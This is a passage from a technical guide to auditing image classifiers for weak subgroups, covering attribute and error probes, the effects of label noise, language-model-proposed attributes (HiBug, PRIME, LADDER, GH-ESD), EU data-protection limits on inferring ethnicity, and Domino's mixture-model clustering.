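| Marked indoors, truly indoors | 760 | 76 | 76 | 40 |
| **Observed gap** | | **15 points** | **−2.5 points** | **37.5 points** |

In the middle case, the real gap of 20 points disappears and outdoor photographs look slightly easier. In the last case, the gap appears nearly twice as large. The same overlap would produce an apparent gap of 22.5 points if the classifier were 90% accurate on both groups.

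The auditor can reduce this problem by fitting the probe on an outside model's embeddings instead of the classifier's own activations, so that the probe and the classifier are less likely to get the same images wrong. They can also hand-label a random sample of the test set and compute the gap from those labels alone, which avoids the problem but gives a much less precise estimate. With 300 random images, 60 of them outdoors, a gap of 20 points has a margin of error of about 12 points.

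### Using text prompts in place of labels

With an image-text model, the auditor can skip the hand-labelled training examples. They embed two sentences, such as "a photo taken outdoors" and "a photo taken indoors", and give each image the label of the closer sentence. This is zero-shot labelling. If the image embedding is $x$ and the sentence embeddings are $t_1$ and $t_0$, all of length 1, the image counts as outdoors when

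$$x \cdot t_1 - x \cdot t_0 = x \cdot (t_1 - t_0) > 0$$

This is a linear probe with weights $t_1 - t_0$, so the shrinkage formula also applies to it, and the auditor still needs the 200 hand-checked images to measure its PPV and NPV.

For some classifiers, sentences can also replace the test images. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called DrML for classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings. CLIP embeds text in the same space as images, so an auditor can give such a classifier the embedding of "a photo of a gull in a forest" and check whether it outputs "waterbird". This lets the auditor try combinations that the test set doesn't contain.

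The difficulty is that images and text occupy separate regions of CLIP's embedding space. On COCO, the average distance between an image and its own caption was 1.18, equivalent to a cosine similarity of about 0.30 for vectors of length 1. However, the offset between the two regions is nearly constant. When the DrML team averaged the offset over all the images in a class, the result had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the overall average offset.

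If an image embedding $x$ is roughly its caption's embedding $y$ plus a constant offset $g$, then a linear classifier's score on the image is

$$w \cdot x \approx w \cdot y + w \cdot g$$

The team proved that $w \cdot g$ is zero for a linear classifier trained with regularised squared error if the offset is at right angles to the image embeddings and those embeddings average to zero in the remaining directions. Real embeddings meet these conditions only approximately, so the team also removed the offset directly by subtracting the mean image embedding from every image embedding during training and the mean text embedding from every sentence embedding during testing. A linear classifier that recognised 80 kinds of object in COCO had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.68 on images. On captions, it scored 0.54 without the correction and 0.62 with it.

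The team then tested whether sentences could predict failures on real images. Each classifier below had a weakness introduced on purpose. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. The shape classifier's training images contained only orange triangles and green squares.

| Group | Accuracy predicted from sentences | Accuracy on images |
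|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 33% | 32% |
| Landbirds on water | 70% | 65% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93% | 95% |
| Green triangles | 16% | 6% |
| Orange squares | 30% | 3% |
| Pink triangles | 50% | 99% |
| Red triangles | 57% | 99.5% |

The predictions for birds were close. For shapes, the method found both planted failures but also raised false alarms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues count pink triangles as a correctly identified failure because the training data contained none, yet the classifier labeled nearly all of them correctly. A poor score on sentences is therefore a good reason to collect images of that kind, but the classifier has to be tested on those images to confirm the failure.

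The wording of the prompts also strongly affects how well scores on prompts correlate with accuracy on images. For a classifier of gender from faces, the correlation was 0.18 when the prompts were bare combinations of attributes and 0.70 when they were fluent sentences. Prompts are a poor way to test for texture or orientation, which are hard to put into words.

### Letting a model propose the attributes

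The methods above require the auditor to think of each attribute, such as "outdoors". Several newer methods use a language model or an image-tagging model to suggest attributes, then label the images with them and compare accuracy across the resulting groups.

*HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) gives ChatGPT a short description of the task and collects a list of attributes, such as hair colour or age for a face classifier. BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, generates possible values for each attribute, such as "blond" and "brown", from a representative selection of the data. BLIP then assigns one value of each attribute to every image.

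HiBug tests its method on planted failures from a benchmark by the Domino team. In 457 problems, a classifier's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.7 with an irrelevant feature. HiBug found the right attribute in 84.9% of them and the exact feature in 72.6%. In 99 problems with a rare subgroup, it found the subgroup or a narrower version of it in 80.8% and the exact name in 66.6%. These figures count only hits, so naming many harmless features as well would not lower them.

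ChatGPT doesn't receive the images, so it can miss features specific to a dataset. *HiBug2*, from the same group, gives GPT pairs of images from the dataset and prompts it to describe how they differ. It also prompts GPT for features that could make similar classes hard to tell apart. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, including its sharpness and lighting.

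A long list of attributes can be combined in very many ways. HiBug2 starts with single attributes and adds one at a time, dropping any combination with fewer than ten images, since adding attributes can't make it larger. This made the search about 510 times faster than brute force for combinations of four attributes. The output can still be unmanageable. On a task with five kinds of bear, HiBug2 listed 1,086 groups on which a standard network scored at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy. Many of these groups overlap, and chance probably accounts for some. If a classifier is 78% accurate, its accuracy will be at least 20 points lower on about one in 20 random groups of ten images.

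Results from HiBug illustrate the danger. Chen and colleagues took a classifier that detects lipstick and selected groups whose accuracy was at least 20 points below the overall figure. On new images matching the same descriptions, accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 90.7% across all groups. The classifier was still less accurate on the selected groups, but the gap was about half the minimum required for selection.

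*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) has stricter rules for accepting a group. It tags images with RAM, a model that lists the things and properties it recognises in a picture. A group must have at least 30 images, its accuracy must be at least 30 points below that of its class, and every tag must be necessary. For a group with three tags, for instance, removing any one of them must raise accuracy by at least five points. On 88,400 photographs in 17 animal classes, PRIME found 132 groups in under five minutes.

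One group consisted of black apes hanging from branches, identified by the tags "black", "hanging" and "branch". The classifier was right on 86% of all apes and 42% of this group. On unseen images, accuracy was 41% with all three tags, 55% to 56% with any two, and 69% to 73% with any one. An auditor who tested each tag separately would have found much smaller drops in accuracy. Across all groups, 86% still had an accuracy at least 25 points below that of their class on unseen images.

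Rezaei and colleagues also found that CLIP's embedding space mixes attributes, which is a reason to start from named groups instead of clusters. In CelebA, which records 40 attributes for each face, two faces that shared at least five of them still had a 34% chance of being farther apart in that space than two faces picked at random.

### Errors in automatic labels

All of these methods inherit the mistakes of the model that assigns the labels. The shrinkage formula suggests that these mistakes can matter, although *HiBug2* plays them down on the grounds that a few wrong tags don't change a group's average performance. When Rezaei and colleagues checked RAM on 100 butterfly photographs, 86.85% of the tags it assigned were correct, and it assigned 81.85% of the tags it should have. For a tag that belongs on a fifth of the images, these rates imply an NPV of about 0.955 and a multiplier of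 0.82. A true gap of 22 points would then be measured as about 18, which falls below HiBug2's 20-point cutoff.

Groups defined by several tags contain more mislabeled images than groups defined by one. If three tags are each right 87% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one tag is wrong for about a third of the images in a three-tag group.

LADDER has a different weakness. It looks for attributes in sentences, such as those in radiology reports, instead of a fixed list. The steps in Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, are:

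1. Map the classifier's activations into the space of an image-text model.
2. For one class, subtract the average for images the classifier got wrong from the average for those it got right.
3. Retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences that lie closest to that difference.
4. Have GPT-4o read the sentences and propose attributes on which the classifier may depend, with test sentences for each.
5. Split the images by their similarity to the test sentences and compare error rates.

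On the CXR14 X-rays, LADDER identified chest tubes, the shortcut that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found by hand. The classifier detected about 98% of collapsed lungs in the group with tubes and 31% in the group without.

The hand labels leave little doubt that a gap exists, but 67 points may overstate it. LADDER sorts images using the classifier's own activations, and it picks attributes from the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. An image may therefore be put in the "no tube" group partly because the classifier got it wrong, which violates the independence assumption. LADDER also found an accuracy gap of 19.5 points on mammograms between patients aged 70 or over and everyone else. This problem doesn't affect that result, because the ages came from the patients' records.

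GH-ESD replaces the fixed split with a graded score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, at Apple, designed it mainly for object detectors, which can succeed on one object in an image and fail on the next. A language model proposes full descriptions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", which a list of separate tags can't express. A vision-language model then considers each object and answers yes or no. If its raw scores for the two answers are $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, the object's matching score is

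$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

GH-ESD keeps a description if errors become more common as $c$ rises above 0.5. It tests this by sliding a window along the objects in order of score and taking the steepest slope it finds. A window can hold as few as five objects, so a steep slope may be due to chance. A version based on rank correlation performed just as well and is easier to justify.

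The team tested GH-ESD on a benchmark of known failures that took annotators 1,500 hours to build. On object detection, it reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It also returned 102 groups, while HiBug2 returned 3,666, so a person has far fewer to review. The benchmark is easier than a real audit, though, because the team replaced the detectors' predictions with correct ones everywhere outside the known failures.

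Among the methods compared on image classifiers, Domino's clustering scored a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds, so naming the attributes first could not improve the result, and LADDER scored 0.86. On NICO++, which links many objects to many settings, Domino scored 0.27 under the strongest correlation, LADDER 0.54 and GH-ESD 0.69. FACTS, a more elaborate clustering method, reached 0.62, so the advantage of naming attributes first is smaller than the comparison with Domino suggests.

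### Inferring sex or ethnicity

An auditor could use any of these techniques to label people by sex or ethnicity. HiBug already does something close to this. The attributes for its lipstick classifier include gender and skin tone, which BLIP labels from the photograph.

Such labels are a model's predictions from appearance, which may differ from how people identify, and they are wrong more often for some groups than for others. The worst commercial system in *Gender Shades* mislabelled 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Suppose a probe had the same error rate, made no mistakes on men, and labelled a set of darker-skinned people that was half women. Only 74% of the people it labelled as men would be men (an NPV of 0.74), so a true gap between women and men would look a quarter smaller than it was. The gap would shrink only slightly among lighter-skinned people, and the auditor might wrongly conclude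 that the classifier performs relatively well on darker-skinned women. If the classifier under audit also predicts gender, the two models will probably fail on the same faces, and the observed gap could be either too large or too small.

Inferring ethnicity also raises a problem of consent, because someone who agreed to the use of their photograph did not necessarily agree to have a model guess their ethnicity. A wrong guess attached to a name can also do harm if it leaks. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided some of these difficulties by using photographs of public figures and labelling skin type, which, unlike ethnicity, is visible.

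In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex. An auditor who stores a guess at each person's ethnicity is probably processing such data, even if the guess is wrong. Medical images that can be traced to a patient raise the same issue, whatever attribute the auditor is looking for.

Article 4a of the EU's AI Act provides a specific legal basis for using special-category data to detect and correct bias, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, added the article and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers of high-risk AI systems may use such data only as far as is strictly necessary, and only if they can't detect and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised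 data.

The EU's data protection bodies called for the necessity test in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported, and the final agreement reinstated it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The permission also came before many of the duties it supports, because the same amendments postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

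An auditor in the EU should therefore first consider whether they could answer the question using volunteers who report their own sex and ethnicity, or using synthetic faces. If neither would work, the auditor's record of the reasons is part of the case for strict necessity. An outside auditor who neither builds nor deploys the system should get legal advice before relying on Article 4a.

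## Training a linear probe to predict the classifier's errors

An error probe predicts from an image's embedding whether the audited classifier gets that image right. It doesn't need a list of groups, unlike attribute probes and text prompts, which can only test groups that a person or language model has already suggested. If many of the errors share a feature that the embedding records, the probe can find the direction for that feature, and the auditor can look at the images farthest along it to work out what the feature is.

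In the best-known version, Jain and colleagues fit one linear support vector machine (SVM) per class on CLIP embeddings. An SVM separates two sets of points with a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. A single probe for all classes might learn only that cats are harder to classify than trucks, which the auditor could already see from the accuracy of each class.

### Fitting the probe

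Take the held-out images of one class. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, and let $c_i$ be +1 if the classifier got it right and −1 if it got it wrong. The SVM chooses a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - c_i(w \cdot z_i + b)\big)$$

The sum penalises images that are on the wrong side of the boundary, or on the right side but too close to it. An image adds nothing to the sum when $c_i(w \cdot z_i + b)$ is at least 1. The gap between the two sets is $2/\lVert w \rVert$ wide, so the first term favours a wide gap. The constant $C$ sets the trade-off between the two terms, and a small $C$ gives a simpler probe that allows more mistakes.

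The multipliers $m_i$ are the balanced class weights, usually $n/(2n_+)$ for the $n_+$ images the classifier got right and $n/(2n_-)$ for the $n_-$ it got wrong. With 900 right and 100 wrong, each error has a weight of 5 and each correct prediction a weight of about 0.56. Both sets then have the same total weight, so always predicting "right" gives the probe no advantage.

The full recipe for one class is:

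1. Rescale each coordinate of the embeddings and divide each embedding by its length.
2. Split the held-out images into two halves, keeping all images of one person or patient together.
3. For each candidate value of $C$, fit the probe on one half and score it on the other, then swap the halves.
4. Keep the value of $C$ with the best average balanced accuracy, and record that accuracy as the probe's score.
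5. Refit the probe on all the held-out images with the chosen $C$.
6. Compute the decision value of each test image and sort the images from lowest to highest.

The decision value is

$$h(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

The probe predicts "wrong" when its output is negative. Dividing the output by $\lVert w \rVert$ gives the signed distance from the boundary, so the images with the lowest values are farthest from the boundary on the "wrong" side. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the images the classifier gets right, so $-w$ is the failure direction.

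The probe's ranking is more useful than its yes-or-no predictions, because balanced weights make the probe flag many images that the classifier got right. Suppose the classifier gets 100 images wrong and 900 right, and the probe flags 75 of the errors and 225 of the correct predictions. Only a quarter of the 300 flagged images are then errors. On one class of chest X-rays, Jain and colleagues' probe flagged 28% of the images, although the classifier had got only 13% wrong.

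### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first is high for women and low for men, and the second is high for people with glasses. An auditor fits a probe on photographs of old people and gets $w = (-2, 1)$ and $b = 0.2$. For an old woman with glasses at (0.8, 0.6), the decision value is

$$-2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 + 0.2 = -0.8$$

For an old man with glasses at (−0.8, 0.6), it is $1.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.4$.

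| Photograph | Embedding | Decision value | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old woman without glasses | (0.8, −0.6) | −2.0 | Wrong |
| Old woman with glasses | (0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | Wrong |
| Old man without glasses | (−0.8, −0.6) | 1.2 | Right |
| Old man with glasses | (−0.8, 0.6) | 2.4 | Right |

Changing the sex moves the decision value by 3.2, while adding or removing glasses moves it by 1.2. The failure direction is $(2, -1)$, or (0.89, −0.45) when scaled to length 1, so it points toward "female" and, to a lesser degree, "without glasses".

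If the classifier got the old woman with glasses wrong, her photograph is on the correct side but still adds a penalty of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ (times its weight and $C$) because it is inside the gap. If the classifier got her right, the penalty is 1.8, with the same scaling. Fitting the SVM leaves some large penalties in place when avoiding them would worsen the fit for the other images.

A real CLIP embedding has hundreds of numbers, and none of them is labelled "female". The auditor has to work out what the direction represents from the images at its two ends, or from captions whose embeddings lie along it.

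### Why a simple probe is better

A more flexible model, such as a deep network, might predict more of the errors. But it could do so by drawing a small region around each difficult image or learning a dozen unrelated rules, which would leave the auditor no single pattern to inspect. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the same reason for using linear probes to detect errors inside language models. A linear probe succeeds only if right and wrong examples lie largely on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

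The probe's simplicity also helps with stray errors. An age classifier will get some images of old men wrong because of odd lighting or a hand across the face. A linear probe can't fit each of these errors separately, so they have little effect on it, and its predictions mostly reflect what the largest number of errors have in common.

A linear probe can miss patterns that are easy to describe. Suppose the classifier fails only on women with glasses and men without them. With one photograph at each of the four positions in the table, the embeddings of the two failures add up to zero, as do those of the two successes. The sum of penalties is then at least 4 for any $w$, and it equals 4 when $w = 0$. The best solution is therefore $w = 0$, which has no direction.

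### Reading the score

The probe's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors it flags and the share of correct predictions it leaves unflagged. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, but a probe that finds a strong and simple failure can still score far below 1. For example, Jain and colleagues' age classifier is about 90% accurate on old men and 54% accurate on old women. Given equal numbers of each, a probe that flagged every woman and no men would flag 82% of the errors and leave 63% of the correct predictions unflagged. It would score only 0.72, because the classifier gets many old women right and some old men wrong.

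A score near 0.5 means that the probe found no simple pattern in this embedding. The classifier may still have weak groups, because the pattern may not be linear, as with the glasses, or the failing group may be so small that most errors fall outside it.

The embedding may also lack the feature that would predict the errors. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) examined five frozen models with linear probes and reports that information about small lesions was lost. If a classifier failed on small lesions, an error probe trained on such embeddings could score near 0.5 no matter how many errors it had to learn from. Repeating the probe with a second embedding model is a quick way to check for this problem.

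A probe also cannot learn from failures that the held-out data don't contain. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GH-ESD, note that in error discovery generally, statistics alone may not reveal a failure that is underrepresented in the evaluation data.

### Tests on faces

Jain and colleagues' main test used their age classifier. They had deliberately linked age with sex by training the classifier on 24,812 images each of old men and young women but only 6,203 each of old women and young men. They fitted the probes on a balanced set of 7,180 held-out faces and applied them to CelebA's ordinary test set.

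Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images but 89% of those the probes flagged. Their share of the classifier's actual errors was lower, at about 71%, calculated from the reported accuracy for each group. The probes had evidently learned something close to "old woman" and "young man", and they flagged members of those groups whether or not the classifier got them right. This makes the probes poor at predicting individual errors but good at identifying the groups where the classifier often fails.

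To vary the strength of the planted link, the team trained classifiers on data with ratios of the common sex to the rare one ranging from 1 to 8. As the ratio rose, the classifiers became less accurate on the rare groups and the probe's cross-validation score increased. An auditor could therefore use the scores to decide which classes to look at first.

The pattern is weaker when the held-out data are as imbalanced as the training data. The team repeated the test with such data, using 810 images of each rare group and 3,240 of each common one. If the classifier's accuracy on each group stayed the same, women's share of the errors among old people would fall from about 82% to just over half, because there would be four times as many old men as old women. Even so, the probes identified the rare groups better than the classifier's confidence did.

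The probes also found two patterns in CelebA without any planted imbalance, both much weaker than the planted one. Women made up 39.5% of the old people but 55.0% of the classifier's errors on old people. Men made up 31.6% of the young people but 57.1% of the errors on them.

### Tests on missing subclasses

The next experiment concerned rare subgroups. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, has 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. "Aquatic mammals", for instance, contains beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. Jain and colleagues removed 75% of the training images for one subclass, such as beavers, in each broad class, then trained a network to predict the broad classes.

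They then sorted each class's test images by decision value. The depleted subclass dominated the worst-ranked images more consistently than when they sorted by the classifier's confidence. This result held when they doubled the share of the data used for training. Again, the probe's score rose as they removed more of a subclass, and it was higher for the broad classes in which more of the errors came from the depleted subclass.

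The test was somewhat easier than it looks, because for each broad class the team depleted the subclass on which an ordinary network already did worst. The beavers were therefore both rare and hard to classify, and a subclass that was only rare might have stood out less.

Another experiment tested a failure unrelated to what the images show. The team added noise to 10% of the ImageNet training images and to half of the held-out and test images. The resulting network was about 12 points less accurate on noisy test images than on clean ones, and the probes ranked noisy images as likely errors more reliably than the network's confidence did. The worst-ranked images weren't always noisy, though. Some of those for the tench, a fish, showed it in strange positions.

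### Comparison with the classifier's own confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for each class, and the highest is the usual measure of confidence. Sorting the images by confidence is the obvious alternative to an error probe and needs no second model. The probe isolated the planted group better than confidence did in all of the tests above. In the main test on faces, it also beat three other methods: confidence after stopping the training early, the confidence of a deliberately biased second classifier, and Domino. The comparison with Domino was narrow, however, because the team let Domino form only two groups.

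The evidence favours using confidence to predict individual errors. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared many ways of ranking an image classifier's predictions from most to least trustworthy. Some scores were based on distances between the classifier's features, and researchers had mostly designed these to detect unfamiliar inputs. When used alone, they consistently did worse than confidence. They mostly measured how well an image fitted its class, which confidence already reflects.

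Confidence can miss changes in a network's features because it is a single number. In a network with 768 features, a small change can affect confidence along only one direction and leaves it almost unchanged along the other 767. Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, removes the main directions of variation from an image's features. It then measures how far the remainder is from that of correctly classified training images in the predicted class, and combines this distance with confidence. The combination matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 test conditions across five networks.

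The improvements were often small. For two versions of the same network, CANARY raised the AUC for separating right from wrong predictions by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points. The gain was larger for the version whose confidence was less reliable. CANARY helped most on unusual natural images, such as drawings of objects or photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

An auditor should start with the classifier's confidence when deciding which predictions a person should double-check, and fit an error probe to find out whether the mistakes have something in common. The probe may be the only option for commercial systems that return only a label.

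### Recent attempts to predict errors from embeddings

Newer research mostly focuses on predicting individual errors, so it shows how much information about errors an embedding holds rather than how well a probe finds groups. The results vary widely by task.

CLIP's own mistakes are fairly predictable from its internal embeddings. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) used CLIP as the classifier and passed its embeddings through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each one as a very long list of features, most of which are zero. It then gave the 300 strongest of the 49,152 features to a five-layer network, which predicted whether CLIP was right or wrong with an AUC of 0.939 on CIFAR-10, 0.856 on CIFAR-100 and 0.814 on ImageNet.

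In a comparison of design choices, the version trained on the raw embeddings did worst on all three datasets. This suggests that separating an embedding into simpler features could also help a linear error probe, though Ma and colleagues didn't test one. Their test images included photographs that were artificially corrupted or deliberately altered to fool a classifier. Some of the reported success may come from recognising these images, which wouldn't appear in an audit on ordinary data.

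An image's embedding alone may not be enough to predict errors when the candidate answers change. *ViLU* (2025) compared ways of predicting CLIP's errors. Several learned predictors beat the confidence baseline on 13 ordinary classification datasets, but one learned predictor fell below it on large collections of captioned images, where the candidate answers vary. The paper concluded that a predictor has to take account of the candidate answers as well as the image. For example, a photograph of a wolf is harder to classify when the alternatives are dog breeds than when they are vehicles. Jain and colleagues largely avoid this problem by fitting one probe per class on a fixed set of classes.

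Error probes can also fail to generalize to new situations. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) used a robot model's embeddings to predict which kind of failure would occur. On a real robot, the probe's balanced accuracy on familiar tasks was 171% higher than that of always guessing the most common failure, but on new tasks it was only 8% higher.

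Errors have been hardest to predict for language models. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from the text of an exam question whether a language model would answer it correctly. They combined 41 language models, four kinds of text embedding and three simple classifiers, including two forms of logistic regression. Most of the 492 combinations did little better than chance, and the best had an AUC near 0.7. Performance fell further on questions from a different test. A question's embedding mostly records its subject and wording, which may have little to do with whether a particular model can solve it. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor results, because the dataset held 11,383 questions.

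### Too few errors

A probe learns the pattern from the errors, so the number of errors matters more than the number of images. With 70 errors among 1,000 images, a probe that flagged images by coin toss would have a balanced accuracy between about 0.44 and 0.56 95% of the time. With ten errors, the range would be 0.34 to 0.66, so a score of 0.6 would be weak evidence that the probe had learned anything.

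The length of the embedding makes this worse. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, each broad class had about 500 held-out images, so each round of two-fold cross-validation fitted a probe on about 250. The CLIP model produces 512 numbers per image. With more numbers per image than training images, the probe can fit the half it was trained on almost perfectly, whatever the labels are, so only its score on the other half is informative.

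That score is also slightly too high, because the auditor picks the value of $C$ that maximises it. A permutation test corrects for this and for the small sample. The auditor shuffles the "right" and "wrong" labels among the images and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of $C$, a few hundred times. If the real score isn't clearly above nearly all the shuffled ones, the direction is probably noise. The auditor can also fit the probe separately on each half of the data and compute the cosine similarity between the two weight vectors. If they point in unrelated directions, the auditor shouldn't interpret either.

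### Wrong labels and hard images

Wrong labels in the held-out data matter most for accurate classifiers, because they make up a larger share of the recorded errors. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 50 of 1,000 images, and 20 other images have wrong labels. If the classifier predicts the true class for those 20, they are recorded as errors too, and 20 of the 70 recorded errors (29%) are false.

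Random labelling mistakes mostly make the pattern noisier. Jain and colleagues also tested their method on handwritten digits tinted red or green, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The probe's score still rose as they strengthened the link between colour and label in the training data.

Systematic labelling mistakes are more dangerous because they have their own direction in the embedding space, which the probe can learn. If annotators often labelled blonde women in dim light as "not blond", a good classifier's predictions would differ from the labels on exactly those photographs. The probe would then identify "women in dim light" as a failure, probably with a high score. The auditor should check the labels of the 50 or so worst-ranked images before drawing conclusions about the classifier.

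The direction may also reflect images that are hard for other classifiers. On ImageNet, Jain and colleagues found the test images closest to the descriptions that best matched a small network's failure directions. A larger network of the same type and a vision transformer also did worse on those images. The weakness is real, but it may come from the training data or the task rather than from anything specific to the audited classifier.

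### Several failures in one class

The probe's most serious limitation is that it learns only one failure direction per class. Suppose a class has two failing groups, one along (1, 0) in the embedding space and one along (0, 1). The probe's direction will lie between them, and the image it ranks as most likely to fail will be one that resembles both groups a little. If the groups lie along (1, 0) and (−1, 0), they can cancel out.

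*Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case among the aquatic mammals of CIFAR-100. The classifier was right on 54.6% of the class overall, but on only 34% of beavers and 37% of whales. The "right" end of the probe's direction matched dolphins and otters, on which the classifier did well, but the "wrong" end represented neither beavers nor whales.

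Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, measured the effect with precision-at-10:

| Dataset | Failing groups | Error probe | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | One in each class | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CelebA, hair colour | One, in the "blond" class | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| NICO++, strongest correlation | Five in each class | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The probe was slightly behind on the simple datasets. On NICO++ it scored only 0.19, but the highest score it could get there was 0.20. It returns one list of ten images per class, and the five failing groups don't overlap, so their shares of that list add up to at most 1 and average at most 0.20. A score of 0.19 therefore means that nearly all of the probe's ten worst images belonged to some failing group, though the probe couldn't separate one group from another.

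One remedy is to extract several directions in turn. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' method, DIM, uses partial least squares, a technique that looks for directions in two sets of measurements that vary together. For each image it takes the CLIP embedding $z$ and a short list $s$ of facts about the classifier's behaviour, such as its loss and whether it was right. With both centred on zero, it finds the directions $w$ and $v$, each of length 1, that maximise the average of

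$$(w \cdot z)(v \cdot s)$$

It then subtracts what these directions explain from both $z$ and $s$ and repeats the search on the remainder, so each round gives a new candidate direction. DIM assigns every held-out image to the direction on which the image scores highest, and reports the groups on which the classifier is least accurate.

On CIFAR-100, DIM detected 57.5% of the weak subclasses, compared with 45.0% for the single-direction probe and 35.0% for Domino. These margins are thin. If the score is the share of each class's two weakest subclasses that a method identified, picking two of the five subclasses at random would score 40% on average. A version of DIM that chose directions with PCA, without using the classifier's behaviour, still reached 52.5%.

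## Clustering embeddings to find several failing groups

Clustering can separate several failures within one class because each group gets its own centre in the embedding space. Yenamandra and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which nearly everything on grass was a bird. When they clustered the bird photographs, the classifier was 100% accurate on a group of birds on grass, but only 21% accurate on a group of birds on water and 22% on a group of birds at sunset. An error probe would have returned a single list that mixed the water and sunset photographs.

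The simplest clustering method, k-means, assigns each example to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. It does not use the classifier's errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding each example's loss to its embedding as an extra number often fails to find groups where the classifier does poorly, probably because the other numbers outweigh the loss. Newer methods differ mainly in how they combine the errors with the embedding.

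### Domino's mixture model

Domino assumes that the following process produced each held-out example:

1. Pick a slice $j$ with probability $\pi_j$.
2. Draw an embedding $z$ from that slice's Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with mean $\mu_j$ and a separate variance for each coordinate.
3. Draw a true label $y$ from the slice's label probabilities, $P_j(y)$.
4. Draw the classifier's prediction $\hat y$ from the slice's prediction probabilities, $\hat P_j(\hat y)$.

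One slice might be a cloud of similar X-rays in which 90% of patients have a collapsed lung but the classifier predicts one for only 20%. Domino has to work backwards from the examples to the slices. It gives example $i$ a share of membership in each slice:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j \, N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,\big[P_j(y_i)\,\hat P_j(\hat y_i)\big]^{\gamma}}{\sum_m \pi_m \, N(z_i;\mu_m,\Sigma_m)\,\big[P_m(y_i)\,\hat P_m(\hat y_i)\big]^{\gamma}}$$

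Here $N$ is the Gaussian density, which is high when the embedding is near the slice's centre. The exponent $\gamma$ sets the weight of the label and prediction relative to the embedding.

Domino fits the slices by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between computing every example's membership shares from the current slices and updating the slices from those shares. The new $\pi_j$ is the average share in slice $j$, the new $\mu_j$ is the average embedding weighted by the shares, and the new label and prediction probabilities are frequencies weighted the same way. The overall fit never gets worse from one round to the next, and the process stops when the fit no longer improves.

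Suppose slices A and B are equally common. An X-ray has an embedding density of 0.1 under A and 0.4 under B, so it looks more like the members of B. But the X-ray shows a collapsed lung that the classifier missed, and that pair of label and prediction has a probability of 0.8 in A and 0.1 in B. A's share is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8^{\gamma}}{0.1 \times 0.8^{\gamma} + 0.4 \times 0.1^{\gamma}}$$

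| $\gamma$ | A's share | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | The embedding alone |
| 1 | 0.67 | Both, with the error outweighing the embedding |
| 10 | Nearly 1 (odds of about 268 million to 1) | The error alone |

Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10, which looks extreme in this example but is less so with a real embedding. Suppose an embedding has 128 numbers and each is 1.2 times as likely under B as under A. The whole embedding is then about 14 billion times as likely under B, so at $\gamma = 1$ the error would make almost no difference. An auditor who clusters on fewer dimensions will therefore probably need a smaller $\gamma$.

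The result of expectation-maximisation depends on where it starts. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from k-means clusters, the slices mixed false alarms with correct detections. They instead start each slice in one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts every combination of true label and prediction. Two classes give four cells, so at least six of Domino's 25 slices start in each. Small random differences let slices from the same cell diverge.

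Many of the 25 slices will contain mostly correct predictions. Domino returns those with the largest difference between labels and predictions, summed over the classes $c$:

$$\sum_{c} \big|\hat P_j(c) - P_j(c)\big|$$

The slice with 90% collapsed lungs and 20% positive predictions scores 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. But a slice with equal numbers of false alarms and missed cases, and nothing else, scores 0 even though every prediction in it is wrong. The auditor should therefore also check the accuracy of all 25 slices.

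### Clustering without the errors

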